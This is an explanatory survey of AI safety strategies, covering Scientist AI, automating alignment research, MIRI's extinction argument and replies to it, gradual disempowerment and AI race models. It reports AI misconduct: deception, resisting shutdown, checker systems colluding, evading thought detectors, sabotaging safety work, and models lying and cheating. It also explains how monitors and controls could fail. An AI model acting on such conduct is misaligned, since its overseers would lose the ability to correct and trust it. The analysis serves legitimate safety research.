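Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers could build very advanced AI as a large collection of services rather than as a single agent. Each service would do a bounded job with limited time and resources. Developers could automate research this way too, including research on new services. In vaccine development, for example, one service might search the literature, another propose molecules and a third predict side effects, while people choose among the results. None of these services would need a goal beyond its own job.

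Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could make such specialists by using a broad, non-agentic system to train narrower ones, which would inherit some of its skill but know only about the relevant science.

Drexler's approach makes each part easier to align but leaves the behaviour of the whole uncertain. A service that writes advertisements and another that measures sales could together manipulate customers, although neither was built to do so. Somebody could also connect the services into an agent, or use the automated research to design one. Splitting up the work suits vaccine design better than running a company, where a manager has to pursue one aim for years and adapt to surprises. By 2025 the leading companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents, which suggests they expected customers to pay for that flexibility.

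### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a system that understands the world without trying to change it. LawZero, the non-profit developing his design, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and means of acting. Its "Scientist AI" would have as much intelligence as possible and very little of the other two.

In the 2025 version, one component proposes theories to explain the data, and another weighs those theories and answers questions with a probability. The system can suggest experiments whose results would best decide between rival theories, and people then carry them out. Bengio and colleagues expect extra computing power to make the system safer as well as more accurate, because its training has a single correct answer for each well-posed question and more computation brings it closer to that answer.

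Scientist AI would learn from relabelled text, a change to training meant to keep goals out of the system. Ordinary language models learn to continue text that people wrote, so they may pick up people's motives along with their knowledge. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's claim that its product is safe enters the training data only as a record that the company made the claim on a certain date. The system separately judges whether the product is safe, using all the evidence.

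The other change is "consequence invariance", which means that developers never select or reward the system for what happens after it gives an answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, illustrate it with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, with odds that are affected by the published forecast. A system steering the number toward 5 would push it up from below 5 and down from above. A consequence-invariant system has to treat up and down as mirror images around zero, so it cannot steer toward 5, though it could still steer toward zero. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues do not analyse.

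They also prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous system. They sort all the systems that training could produce into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. If R is the largest share of dangerous systems in any band before training, and C is the greatest factor by which training can increase that share, the chance of getting a dangerous system is at most C × R. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

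The result is reassuring only if C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because a disaster would require many coordinated errors and training never rewards such coordination. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users, and for each user the system has to wrongly approve 100 of the chatbot's replies. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They warn that the theorem does not assume independence. Independence is also the assumption most likely to fail, because a system with a hidden aim would make all 10,000 errors for the same reason.

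They answer that a hidden aim would show up in the system's explanations or make its answers less accurate, which training penalises. It would also need a more complicated theory of the world, and each extra bit halves a theory's starting probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely. But they accept that a system might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which nobody could inspect. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous systems in one band, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

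Bengio and colleagues set out what the relabelling has to achieve but have not yet supplied a complete method. Their safety argument also does not cover misuse or honest mistakes. The design gives up a standard way to train agents, which is to have them learn from the results of their own actions. It also withholds answers when the predicted danger is too high, so somebody has to define danger. They say that a definition that could withstand determined exploitation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they think an imperfect one is good enough for a system that is not trying to exploit it.

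### Alignment research by AI

Apart from Goertzel's guardian, none of these systems would by itself stop someone else from building a dangerous one. They would have to help people prevent that, or help them align a more capable system. Many researchers therefore want moderately capable AI to do alignment research before anyone builds something more capable. OpenAI's former "superalignment" team had this aim. Sam Bowman of Anthropic argues in *The Checklist* that adequate safeguards for the most capable models will probably exist only if AI has greatly accelerated safety research beforehand.

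Carlsmith identifies three factors that determine whether people can develop advanced AI safely. Safety progress is their ability to develop new levels of capability without disaster, risk evaluation is their ability to track and forecast the danger, and capability restraint is their ability to hold back when necessary. He compares them to what explorers need in a cave full of toxic slime, which is a lamp to melt the slime, a torch to see it, and enough self-control to stand still until the way is clear. A developer has to keep its "capability frontier", the most powerful system it has built, within its "safety range", which extends to the most powerful system it could build safely.

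More capable AI speeds up the development of still more capable systems, but it can also do alignment research, strengthen computer security, forecast risks or help countries verify an agreement to slow down. Suppose that AI will become dangerous after ten more years of capability research at today's pace, and that making it safe also takes ten years at today's pace. If AI then makes capability research ten times as fast, the danger arrives in one year.

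| Effect of AI on safety research | Time to finish the safety work | Pause needed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 10 years | 9 years |
| Ten times as fast, except for human checking, which is a fifth of the work | 2.8 years | 1.8 years |
| Ten times as fast throughout | 1 year | none |

Carlsmith calls the best time for this work the "sweet spot". A gain in capability there can add more safety than danger, but only under several conditions:

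- The systems are good enough to improve safety greatly, but cannot overpower humanity given the precautions in place.
- People can get useful safety work out of them and recognise it when they see it.
- Laboratories spend enough computing power, money and staff time on that work.
- The systems do not become good at capability research long before they become good at safety research.
- Developers can stay at this level long enough for the work to pay off.

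Carlsmith is not sure that a sweet spot exists. Systems might become very useful for safety only once they could also take over, or progress might be so fast that developers pass the safe level before they can use it. If people can manage only a short pause, he thinks there is a good case for saving it for the sweet spot. This resembles Bostrom's advice to move quickly to AGI and then pause, except that Carlsmith would pause while the systems are still too weak to take over. He also sees reasons to start pausing earlier, since practice may make later pauses easier and people rightly distrust a promise to race ahead and stop at the last moment. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues for at least "building the brakes", because automated researchers also need time.

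In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith sets the first-stage target as AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that this cannot be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because people who could build the superintelligence unaided could also build the automated researchers, and would then finish sooner with their help. The human effort alignment would take is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty. If alignment needs 100,000 person-years of work, the high end of the earlier estimate, 100,000 automated researchers could do it in a year. The extra labour would help much less if nobody could tell which results were correct.

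For this reason Carlsmith worries most about checking the work. He is fairly hopeful about empirical research, where experiments or formal proofs can show whether an idea works. Conceptual research is harder to check because people can only do so by thinking about it, and experts disagree about which existing work is good. He would automate empirical research first and use it to develop better ways of checking conceptual research. People judging a colleague's work also rely on evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right, and they may have no such evidence about an AI system.

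### Competition and the return of agents

A developer who gives up capability may lose to one who does not. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Bengio himself called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible". But a limited system that a laboratory uses for its own safety research needs no customers. Scientist AI could also work alongside a rival's agent instead of replacing it. When the agent proposes an action, such as installing a software update, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action breaks the safety rules under any plausible reading of them, and block the action if that chance were too high.

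This is a good answer for developers whose safety work keeps up with the leading systems, but a much weaker one for those who fall so far behind that their results no longer apply to what others are building. Bengio and colleagues also accept that people may eventually need a safe, agentic superintelligence to defend themselves against a rogue one. In that case, the non-agentic route only postpones the harder alignment problem.

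Users can easily turn a predictor into an agent by asking it for the best next step, carrying out the step, feeding back the result and asking again. Bengio and colleagues describe this conversion and admit that a request for plans could bring back dangerous intermediate goals, such as acquiring power. They would put any agency a system needs in ordinary program code outside the model, where people can inspect it, and have the predictor check each action. A goal written in readable code is easier to correct than one that a model acquired by accident in training.

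However, their 2026 safety argument does not cover agents built in this way. Checking each action separately may also not be enough. Suppose the check allows any action that raises the odds of disaster by no more than 1%. A thousand such actions could multiply the odds by nearly 21,000, from one in a million to about one in 50. Bengio and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest a fixed risk budget for the whole period of use, but they leave the details to future work.

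### Trusting AI to check alignment

Connor Leahy and colleagues (2024), whom Carlsmith quotes, say his kind of plan makes an "ordering error", because people have to align AI before they can safely use it to solve alignment. Mowshowitz calls the plan probably suicidal. He thinks alignment is among the hardest things for an AI to get right, even if it means well, and that mistakes grow as each generation of systems shapes the next. The arithmetic supports his concern about long chains. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on the intended goals, and nobody corrected the failures, the goals would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations.

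Carlsmith separates three worries: people may be unable to tell good safety work from bad, power-seeking systems may sabotage that work, and any system good enough to help with it may already be able to take over. He replies that the automated researchers need only match the best human experts, so people would not have to check the work of a superintelligence, and that the systems may not be plotting. Companies also need to check AI's work in other fields and are likely to invest heavily in doing it well. He admits that their solutions may come too late or may not suit alignment research.

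John Wentworth, commenting on the essay, objected that these categories describe how people argue about the plan and may not match the ways future systems fail. He also pointed out that developers differ in what they can build safely, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith agreed that his essay might rely too much on the existing debate.

The ordering objection is weak where people can check a result without trusting its author. A program can verify a proof even if a hostile system wrote it, and other laboratories can repeat an experiment. The objection is much stronger for conceptual work, such as an argument that a new training method will still be safe for systems beyond human understanding. Bengio and colleagues also distrust agents, because an agent might propose a design with back doors that nobody could detect. They would use Scientist AI for this research instead.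 That would be safer, but laboratories already have agents, and nobody has yet shown that the full Scientist AI design works.

### Keeping control of the research

Critics such as Mowshowitz call planning to let AI take charge "handoverism." They suspect that automating alignment research amounts to the same thing, since whoever designs the next generation of systems decides its goals. Carlsmith says that "hand-off" occurs only when people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research sound and safe. Under his plan, people could let automated research run and intervene when they saw a problem, even if the AI systems were better researchers.

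Laboratory leaders deny that they want to hand control to AI. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei called turning government over to AI a terrible idea, and distinguished that from letting AI do whole tasks such as designing a cancer drug. He said Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude models to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding, and that people may be unable to trust AI's work on alignment. Leike also rejects handing over control. Boaz Barak, another researcher who wants people to stay in charge, would use AI to monitor other AI and keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. But he expects people to lose control on the present course. His plan requires a limit on the speed of progress, and according to Mowshowitz, Barak knows of no good way to set or enforce one.

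These statements are evidence of what laboratories intend, but people can also lose control without choosing to give it up. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" observed that organisations tend to give more and more of themselves over to AI, whatever their original aims, because those that do so succeed. Carlsmith acknowledges that delegating work even to well-behaved systems could weaken people's understanding. A research director who no longer follows the reasoning behind a project has lost most of their control over it, even if they can still veto it.

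Apollo Research wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated, so that outsiders could see a hand-off coming. A laboratory could also automate only as much alignment research as its staff can still check. In the invented example above, human checking cuts a tenfold speed-up to less than fourfold, so a laboratory that keeps this safeguard must be able to pause for nearly two years.

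## The case that no precaution short of alignment is enough

A laboratory that pauses for two years so that its staff can check automated research assumes that the checks would work. Researchers at MIRI think they would not. MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* argues that the expected result of building a superintelligence with anything like present methods is human extinction, whoever builds it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively. Yudkowsky and Soares make the case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

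Yudkowsky published most of the technical reasons in *AGI Ruin* (2022). The alignment he finds missing is much weaker than full value alignment, since he would consider the problem solved if anyone survived. He believes people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months with a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

### The steps of the argument

The argument has four main steps, each of which, if true, rules out certain precautions:

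1. Training does not fix a system's inner goals. Developers can reward the behaviour they observe, but many different goals lead to the same behaviour during training. Better ratings, constitutional AI and longer training therefore cannot guarantee good goals.
2. Goals diverge from what developers intended as ability grows. A fault that developers have corrected in a weak system may return in a stronger one, so they cannot rely on good behaviour at earlier stages.
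3. The first real test allows no second attempt. Developers cannot fix a fault after it has killed everyone, which rules out the capability-first strategy, and tests in safe conditions cannot replace the real one.
4. A superior opponent defeats safeguards. Containment, monitoring and AI systems that check one another would all fail against a system far more intelligent than the people who set them up.

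Developers could avoid all these dangers by building only weak systems, but Yudkowsky argues that any system weak enough to be harmless would also be too weak to stop other developers from building dangerous ones.

### Goals that training leaves open

Engineers build a modern AI system by choosing a learning procedure that adjusts a huge number of values inside the system until it performs well. They do not write its goals, and nobody can read the result in detail. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food rather than a wish for as many descendants as possible. That taste led people to good nutrition until they invented junk food. MIRI expects training for good behaviour to produce goals that lead to that behaviour in familiar conditions but not in new ones.

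Wrong goals are more dangerous in a system that pursues them persistently. MIRI expects a superintelligence to be persistent, because a system that gave up at every obstacle could not finish a long project. A system can be persistent without having desires. The chess program Stockfish, for example, keeps searching for a way to win whatever its opponent does. A system that was equally persistent in the real world would have a reason to get around anyone who tried to switch it off or change its goal.

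Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He considers animal breeding a better analogy than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape what training produces. He thinks that if people had bred humans to be friendly and accept correction, they would quite likely have succeeded across the present range of human behaviour. If the most intelligent of the friendly people had run the breeding, he thinks it might have kept working until far beyond current human ability.

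Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), points to another difference between evolution and AI training. Evolution could not have made people pursue genetic fitness directly, because until recently nobody had the concept. But language models learn what honesty and helpfulness are from human writing before developers train them to be honest and helpful. Carlsmith thinks this makes these concepts more likely to shape the models' goals. They still might not, because a system can pass an ethics test without sharing the values of the people who set it.

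Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever patterns of thought led to it, and that a system need not come to pursue reward itself. This weakens the case for one disaster scenario in *AGI Ruin*, in which a system kills everyone to keep control of its own reward signal, but it does not establish which goals the system would form instead.

Carlsmith's main objection is that an AI's goals can be wrong without being fatal. As he reads the book, its argument assumes that a system will take over the world and push its goals to the extreme, so only exactly right goals would be good enough. He accepts this reasoning for a system that acts on long-term goals of its own. But a system on a partly safe route only has to follow instructions and refuse to seize power in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He imagines one system that avoids lying because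 of the human concept of honesty, and another that does so because of a slightly different concept, "schmonesty". The two would behave differently in some situations, but the second could still be safe if none of those differences led it to seize power.

Yudkowsky thinks that accepting correction conflicts with the reasoning that makes a system capable. He compares it to teaching a system all of arithmetic and also teaching it that 222 plus 222 is 555. The exception might hold on the problems the system practised, but would probably fail on new ones. MIRI also tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself. Christiano gives this failure little weight, because he thinks MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve.

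Carlsmith takes the conflict more seriously. Suppose developers tell a system to earn as much money as it can over ten years, but never to lie. It may find a way to gain power without lying, and each new rule may leave another way open. The system will break a rule for a large enough gain if the rule has too little weight, but it may become too cautious to be useful if the rule has too much. These problems are worst when a system has a great many ways to seize power, so Carlsmith's reply is a better defence of limited systems than of superintelligence.

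### Ability that outgrows alignment

Yudkowsky argues that an AI system's abilities carry over to new situations better than its alignment does, because feedback from the world corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. A system that misunderstands physics makes wrong predictions, which further training corrects. Nothing corrects goals that match the developers' wishes in every case they test but not elsewhere. In his account, people's behavior roughly served to spread their genes until late in their development, when a short burst of new technology gave them contraception, among other things. He expects a similar burst in AI to simultaneously break many of the properties that developers rely on.

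Christiano thinks this jump is unlikely. Laboratories can keep training a system as its ability rises, so they do not have to train it at a low level of intelligence and then use it at a much higher one. He expects AI to get gradually better at improving itself, by doing research much as people do. He thinks that by the time it can double the pace of AI research, it will also be greatly speeding up alignment research.

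*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes how gradual progress could still end in a jump in capability. Developers might progress steadily to systems that can do research on their own, then fail to stop before those systems produce something far more competent than people. Gradual progress is therefore much safer if developers can stop partway.

The two sides also disagree about what current systems show. Carlsmith notes that fairly simple training has made language models behave well even in many situations unlike those they trained on. Since pessimists treat failures, such as the threats Microsoft's Bing chatbot made under the name Sydney, as evidence that alignment is hard, he thinks they should also treat these successes as evidence that it is easier. MIRI regards the successes as superficial, in the way that a trained tiger can learn what happens when it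 attacks its keeper without coming to care about the keeper.

If a weak system would behave well whatever its goals were, its good behaviour is only slight evidence that alignment is easy. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that alignment is hard, and thinks the record so far had a 90% chance of occurring if alignment is easy and an 80% chance if it is hard. They should lower their probability that it is hard to 47%.

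### The first critical try

MIRI argues that a system's behaviour in safe conditions cannot show what it would do if it could really take over. Likewise, it says, giving a candidate power in a board game while they know someone is watching cannot show whether they would abuse real power. A good theory of how training affects later behaviour might help, but nobody has one, and fully testing it would mean giving a superintelligence a real chance to take over.

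Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he says Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments. Researchers already have small models of alignment failures, unmet standards for understanding how a system works, and unanswered theoretical questions. They can also study deception early, although a deceptive system may hide its other faults. Christiano argues that if they fail to solve deception, they are doomed anyway, and if they solve it, they can then study the faults it was hiding. He thinks the single try is a much bigger problem for institutions than for science, because a laboratory can build valuable products without solving alignment.

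Collier, a reviewer quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, argues that people will have more than one chance if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. A commenter on the forum version of *The problem* guessed that three years of work with near-human systems would make a takeover about a third as likely. If the risk starts at MIRI's 90%, that would still leave a 30% risk.

Continuous progress gives developers many attempts at aligning weaker systems, but one system will still be the first that could take power from humans, and they may not know which one it is. Carlsmith accepts that there will be a first safety-critical try. He compares the question of whether the system will behave safely on that try to whether a program trained to recognise cats will recognise one in an unfamiliar kind of picture. The program usually will, though it may make mistakes that a person would not.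 He adds that developers should demand far greater reliability from a system that might destroy the world. A system that refused to misuse power 99.9% of the time would misuse it about 1,000 times in a million dangerous situations.

Those 1,000 failures would be much more dangerous if they happened together. Carlsmith expects that if a few copies of a system misbehaved, people could use the great majority of the others to deal with them. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to cooperate with one another and not with people. Even if they don't cooperate, copies of one system share its flaws, so a situation that makes one fail may make them all fail.

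### Safeguards against a superior opponent

MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed, doing nearly 200 years of thinking every week. Experiments would still take time, so their technology would advance less than 10,000 times as fast, but they could plan as carefully as space probe designers do and manage with few tests. MIRI treats this as the minimum a superintelligence could do, and expects humanity to lose a conflict with it as surely as an eleventh-century army would lose to a modern one.

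The usual safeguards each have a weakness against such an opponent. A system buried deep underground with no connections or human contact might be harmless, but it would be useless. Once people read its output, it can influence them in ways they may not recognise. Yudkowsky compares them to thirteenth-century people who study an air conditioner's design but cannot tell why the air comes out cold, because they do not know the physics.

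Training a system to avoid setting off a detector of dangerous thoughts partly trains it to have dangerous thoughts that the detector misses. Two systems that are supposed to check each other might make a deal instead. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that secretly aims to make staples offers half the universe to the AI checking its designs, which secretly aims to make paperclips, and the checker lets the designs through.

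MIRI also rejects the hope that a superintelligence would keep people alive to trade with them. The law of comparative advantage shows that a stronger party can gain from trading with a weaker one, but it may gain more by taking what the weaker one has. People stopped using horses for work once cars did the job better. A system with almost any goal could use the energy and materials people need to live.

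Christiano agrees with much of this. He thinks humanity would have very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were already running on a server farm, and he considers an abrupt AI coup quite possible. He disagrees mostly about what happens earlier. He expects that before any system can design the microscopic machines in Yudkowsky's scenarios, weaker systems will either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have greatly advanced human research. He also thinks systems could not easily hide their abilities until they were ready to attack, because training favours those that do impressive things.

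Christiano also argues that checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field of research. Developers do not have to trust a checker's motives, because they can select for systems that raise convincing objections to other systems' proposals. This helps if people can tell sound objections from merely persuasive ones. Yudkowsky thinks they could not do this for any plan big enough to protect the world, because the plan would depend on facts they did not know.

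Carlsmith says the book assumes that a system would lose almost nothing by trying to take over the world, so even a slight ambition would be reason enough to try. If most routes to takeover were closed and the rest were risky, an aversion to failure or to certain acts could outweigh that ambition. He considers this most relevant to systems of intermediate ability. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange, smarter-than-human systems to turn down chances to gain power, and thinks people who had to do so should move quickly to a different arrangement. Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, but spoke only for himself.

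Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. Christiano and Carlsmith focus on that last question. Their replies weaken the claim that partial precautions are useless before superhuman AI, but give little reason to think humanity would survive a misaligned superintelligence.

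A 90% chance of extinction is also hard to justify. If each of the four steps were equally likely given the ones before it, each would need a probability of about 97%. At 80% each, the total would be 41%. MIRI would object that many different paths lead to extinction and few avoid it. It argues that ignorance about a system's goals is no ground for hope, just as not knowing whether a lottery ticket will win does not make the odds even. This is a good reason to fear a system with random goals, but it does not show how likely developers are to end up with one.

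### Systems that stop imitating people

Steven Byrnes reaches a pessimistic conclusion through a different argument in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He accepts that current language models are mostly nice, and thinks they picked up much of people's ordinary decency by learning to imitate human writing.

He illustrates how much imitation contributes with partly invented figures for a model proving a difficult theorem. Its chance of success is 1 in 10⁵⁰ before training, 1 in 1,000 after it has learned to imitate text, 1% after training on ratings, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Imitation accounts for 47 of the about 49.5 factors of ten by which the chance improves, or 95%.

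Byrnes expects a new kind of "brain-like" AI that learns what to do from rewards, without imitation. In his example, a person without social instincts sees a man queueing for ice cream. The person learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but feels no pressure to fit in and does not care whether the man enjoys himself. A brain-like system would likewise learn about people as facts it could use. Byrnes thinks that unless developers found a new alignment technique, the system would behave kindly only until betrayal served its goals better.

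Language models could move in the same direction. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards success by any available means, and Byrnes cites users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. If he is right, the good behaviour of a model trained mostly by imitation is poor evidence that an equally capable model trained mostly by rewards will behave well.

Byrnes finds it bizarrely over-optimistic to put the chance of disaster at 50% or less, but he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky. They disagree about the comparison with evolution, the role of preferences about outcomes, and how narrow the target is. Byrnes is looking for a reward function that would make an AI find kindness rewarding in itself, as most people do, but nobody has written one yet. His forecast depends on brain-like AI arriving, or on training by reward largely replacing imitation in language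 models.

### Losing power to aligned systems

People might lose control of the future even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions can neglect people and still thrive.

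A government that got most of its revenue from automated industry would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as has happened in some states that depend on oil revenue. Economic and political losses could also reinforce each other. People who had lost their economic power would have less say in politics, and a government that did not need them would be less likely to protect their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could lead to a permanent loss of human influence, which would be an existential catastrophe even if no AI system had rebelled.

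People with aligned AI could ask it to warn them and help them stop the process. But they would have to act while they still had enough power, and act together, because a company or country that kept people in their jobs might lose to one that did not. Limited alignment does not solve this problem, because each system serves whoever controls it. A superintelligence with full value alignment might solve it, if it acted for humanity as a whole. The argument rests on reasoning about incentives and historical comparisons, because no society has yet replaced most of its workers.

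### The effect on the choice of route

MIRI's argument can change the best choice even for people who think it is probably wrong. In the illustrative table, someone who gives the easy, middling and hard worlds probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5% should prefer the partly safe route, which scores 0.823 against 0.8125 for alignment-first. The table could also include a "fatal" world in which every launch without full alignment fails. That assumption is slightly stronger than MIRI's claim, since Yudkowsky would accept less than full alignment if anyone could achieve it.

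Capability-first and the partly safe route both score 0 in the fatal world. Let x be the probability of that world, with the probabilities of the other three worlds reduced in proportion, and let s be the chance that alignment-first succeeds there. Alignment-first beats the partly safe route if s × x > 0.0105 × (1 − x), that is, if x > 0.0105 ÷ (0.0105 + s). The last column of the table shows the same calculation for someone who is initially 95% sure that alignment is easy and so prefers capability-first.

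| Chance that alignment-first succeeds in the fatal world | Belief in that world needed, starting from 60% / 35% / 5% | Belief needed, starting from 95% / 4% / 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 3% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 43% |
| 5% | 17% | 60% |
| 1% | 51% | 88% |

Someone who believed in the fatal world only because of MIRI's four steps would need to give each step a probability of about 43% to reach the 3% in the first row, and about 85% to reach 51%. The chance that a long delay leads to success therefore matters as much as the argument for catastrophe.

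The 3% threshold is low partly because the two routes were almost equal to begin with. If the partly safe route did 0.05 better in the middling world, the threshold would be 8.5%.

MIRI is confident of catastrophe but also pessimistic about delay. It could easily imagine alignment taking several generations of researchers, and thinks it extremely unlikely that the world has that long. At 90% belief in the fatal world, alignment-first still scores higher if its chance of success there is more than about 1 in 850, but the gain may be small. With a 1% chance of success, alignment-first scores 0.090 and the partly safe route 0.082.

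Gradual disempowerment mainly affects the easy world, where systems do what their owners want. The partly safe route scores 0.93 there. With the original beliefs and no fatal world, it loses its lead if the loss of human power lowers that score by more than 0.0175 and does no harm to alignment-first. But people who wait for full alignment would probably use weaker AI throughout the economy in the meantime, so they could lose power too.

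### A ban, then enhanced researchers

MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that people can build it without destroying themselves. MIRI thinks rules in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough, because a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone.

MIRI's most urgent proposal is an "off switch" for frontier AI development. To build it, governments would identify the developers, track the necessary hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites and agree on who could order a shutdown. MIRI hopes that governments unwilling to accept a full ban will still build the switch, since it could also help with smaller accidents, such as bots spreading false information during a health emergency.

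In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that people could not just decide not to build AGI, because the chips were everywhere and the algorithms kept improving. He argued that restraint by all the powerful developers would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. A permanent ban would therefore have to stop both. Christiano agreed that restricting powerful computers by ordinary political means would be a historically unusual success, but he gave it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gave humanity's survival. Whether a ban could hold depends largely on how developers and countries compete.

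Somebody would still have to solve alignment during the ban. MIRI doubts that a well-funded crash programme could do it, because those in charge would have to pick out sound proposals from researchers with strong incentives to exaggerate, and reject every proposal if none were sound. It thinks too few people have the expertise to do this.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore favour using the time to make some people much more intelligent, so that they can work on alignment. Enhanced researchers might have better ideas and would be better at spotting bad ones. Unlike AIs doing the same research, they would start with human motives.

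If enhancement meant selecting or editing embryos, the first enhanced researchers could not start work for about 25 years. At the current death rate, more than 1.5 billion people would die in that time. On the person-affecting view, such a wait is very hard to justify unless an earlier launch would almost certainly kill everyone. Waiting does much less harm on the impersonal view, because with a background risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, even a 50-year wait would reduce humanity's chance of reaching a good future by only about 5%.

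Smarter people might also find faster ways to build dangerous AI, so the ban would have to restrain them too. They could gain great influence over everyone else's future, and intelligence alone would not make them trustworthy.

Even people who share MIRI's fears disagree about whether to demand so much. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes incrementalists who prefer a moderate approach because it keeps academics, companies and governments willing to listen. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might respond to a blunt one. Both groups have reason to support the off switch, because governments could use it to enforce either a short pause for safety research or a ban lasting generations.

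## How competition between developers changes the choice

Until governments build such an off switch, a laboratory that waits cannot make its rivals wait too. If a rival launches an unsafe superintelligence in the meantime, waiting will not have protected anyone. Each developer therefore has to guess how others will behave as well as how difficult alignment is.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability, then chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's level of safety is also the chance that the AI works as intended.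 If the winner chose 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with no enmity does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Capability varies evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. All n teams choose the same level of safety, s, so each has a 1 in n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is enmity, so the team gains ε × s × e ÷ μ. But in the 1 in n cases where it would have won anyway, it is more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses ε ÷ n. Teams keep lowering their safety until the gain and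 the loss are equal, at s = μ ÷ (e × n). If this is more than 1, they choose complete safety.

Adding teams raises the danger because each team gains as much as before by lowering its safety standards but is less likely to be harmed by doing so. Its lower standards harm it only if it wins, and a team with four rivals would win only one time in five. If μ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

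Information about capabilities also raises the danger. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes fewer precautions. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest always wins, but it has to cut its safety enough to deter the runner-up. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and has a safety level of s. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The two are equal when s = Δ ÷ e, so that is the highest safety level at which the leader can still deter the runner-up. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% risk of disaster.

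The table uses the paper's formulas with μ = 2, so the range of capability is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

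More teams can occasionally make the race safer. When μ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

Leading laboratories now sell their models and publish test scores, so the last column probably fits them best. But secrecy would not necessarily help. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it makes it harder for rivals to build the trust they need for an agreement, and governments could hardly verify a pause without knowing what each laboratory can do. The paper's remedies are to merge teams, share discoveries, agree on common aims and favour kinds of research in which recklessness brings little advantage.

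In the model, teams choose once and cannot threaten, bargain or respond to one another over time. It also assumes that safety only slows teams down, although in practice customers may pay more for a reliable product. Because of these simplifications, the percentages are useful mainly for comparing one kind of race with another.

### Races that fear does not stop

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which the winner gains a sizeable advantage and everyone shares the catastrophe. Developers in the model launch early however large the catastrophe is. Many people expect a large enough danger to restrain everyone, and economic theory gives them some support, since an investor who faces a costly and irreversible mistake usually gains by waiting, but the paper argues that this reasoning fails in a race to AGI.

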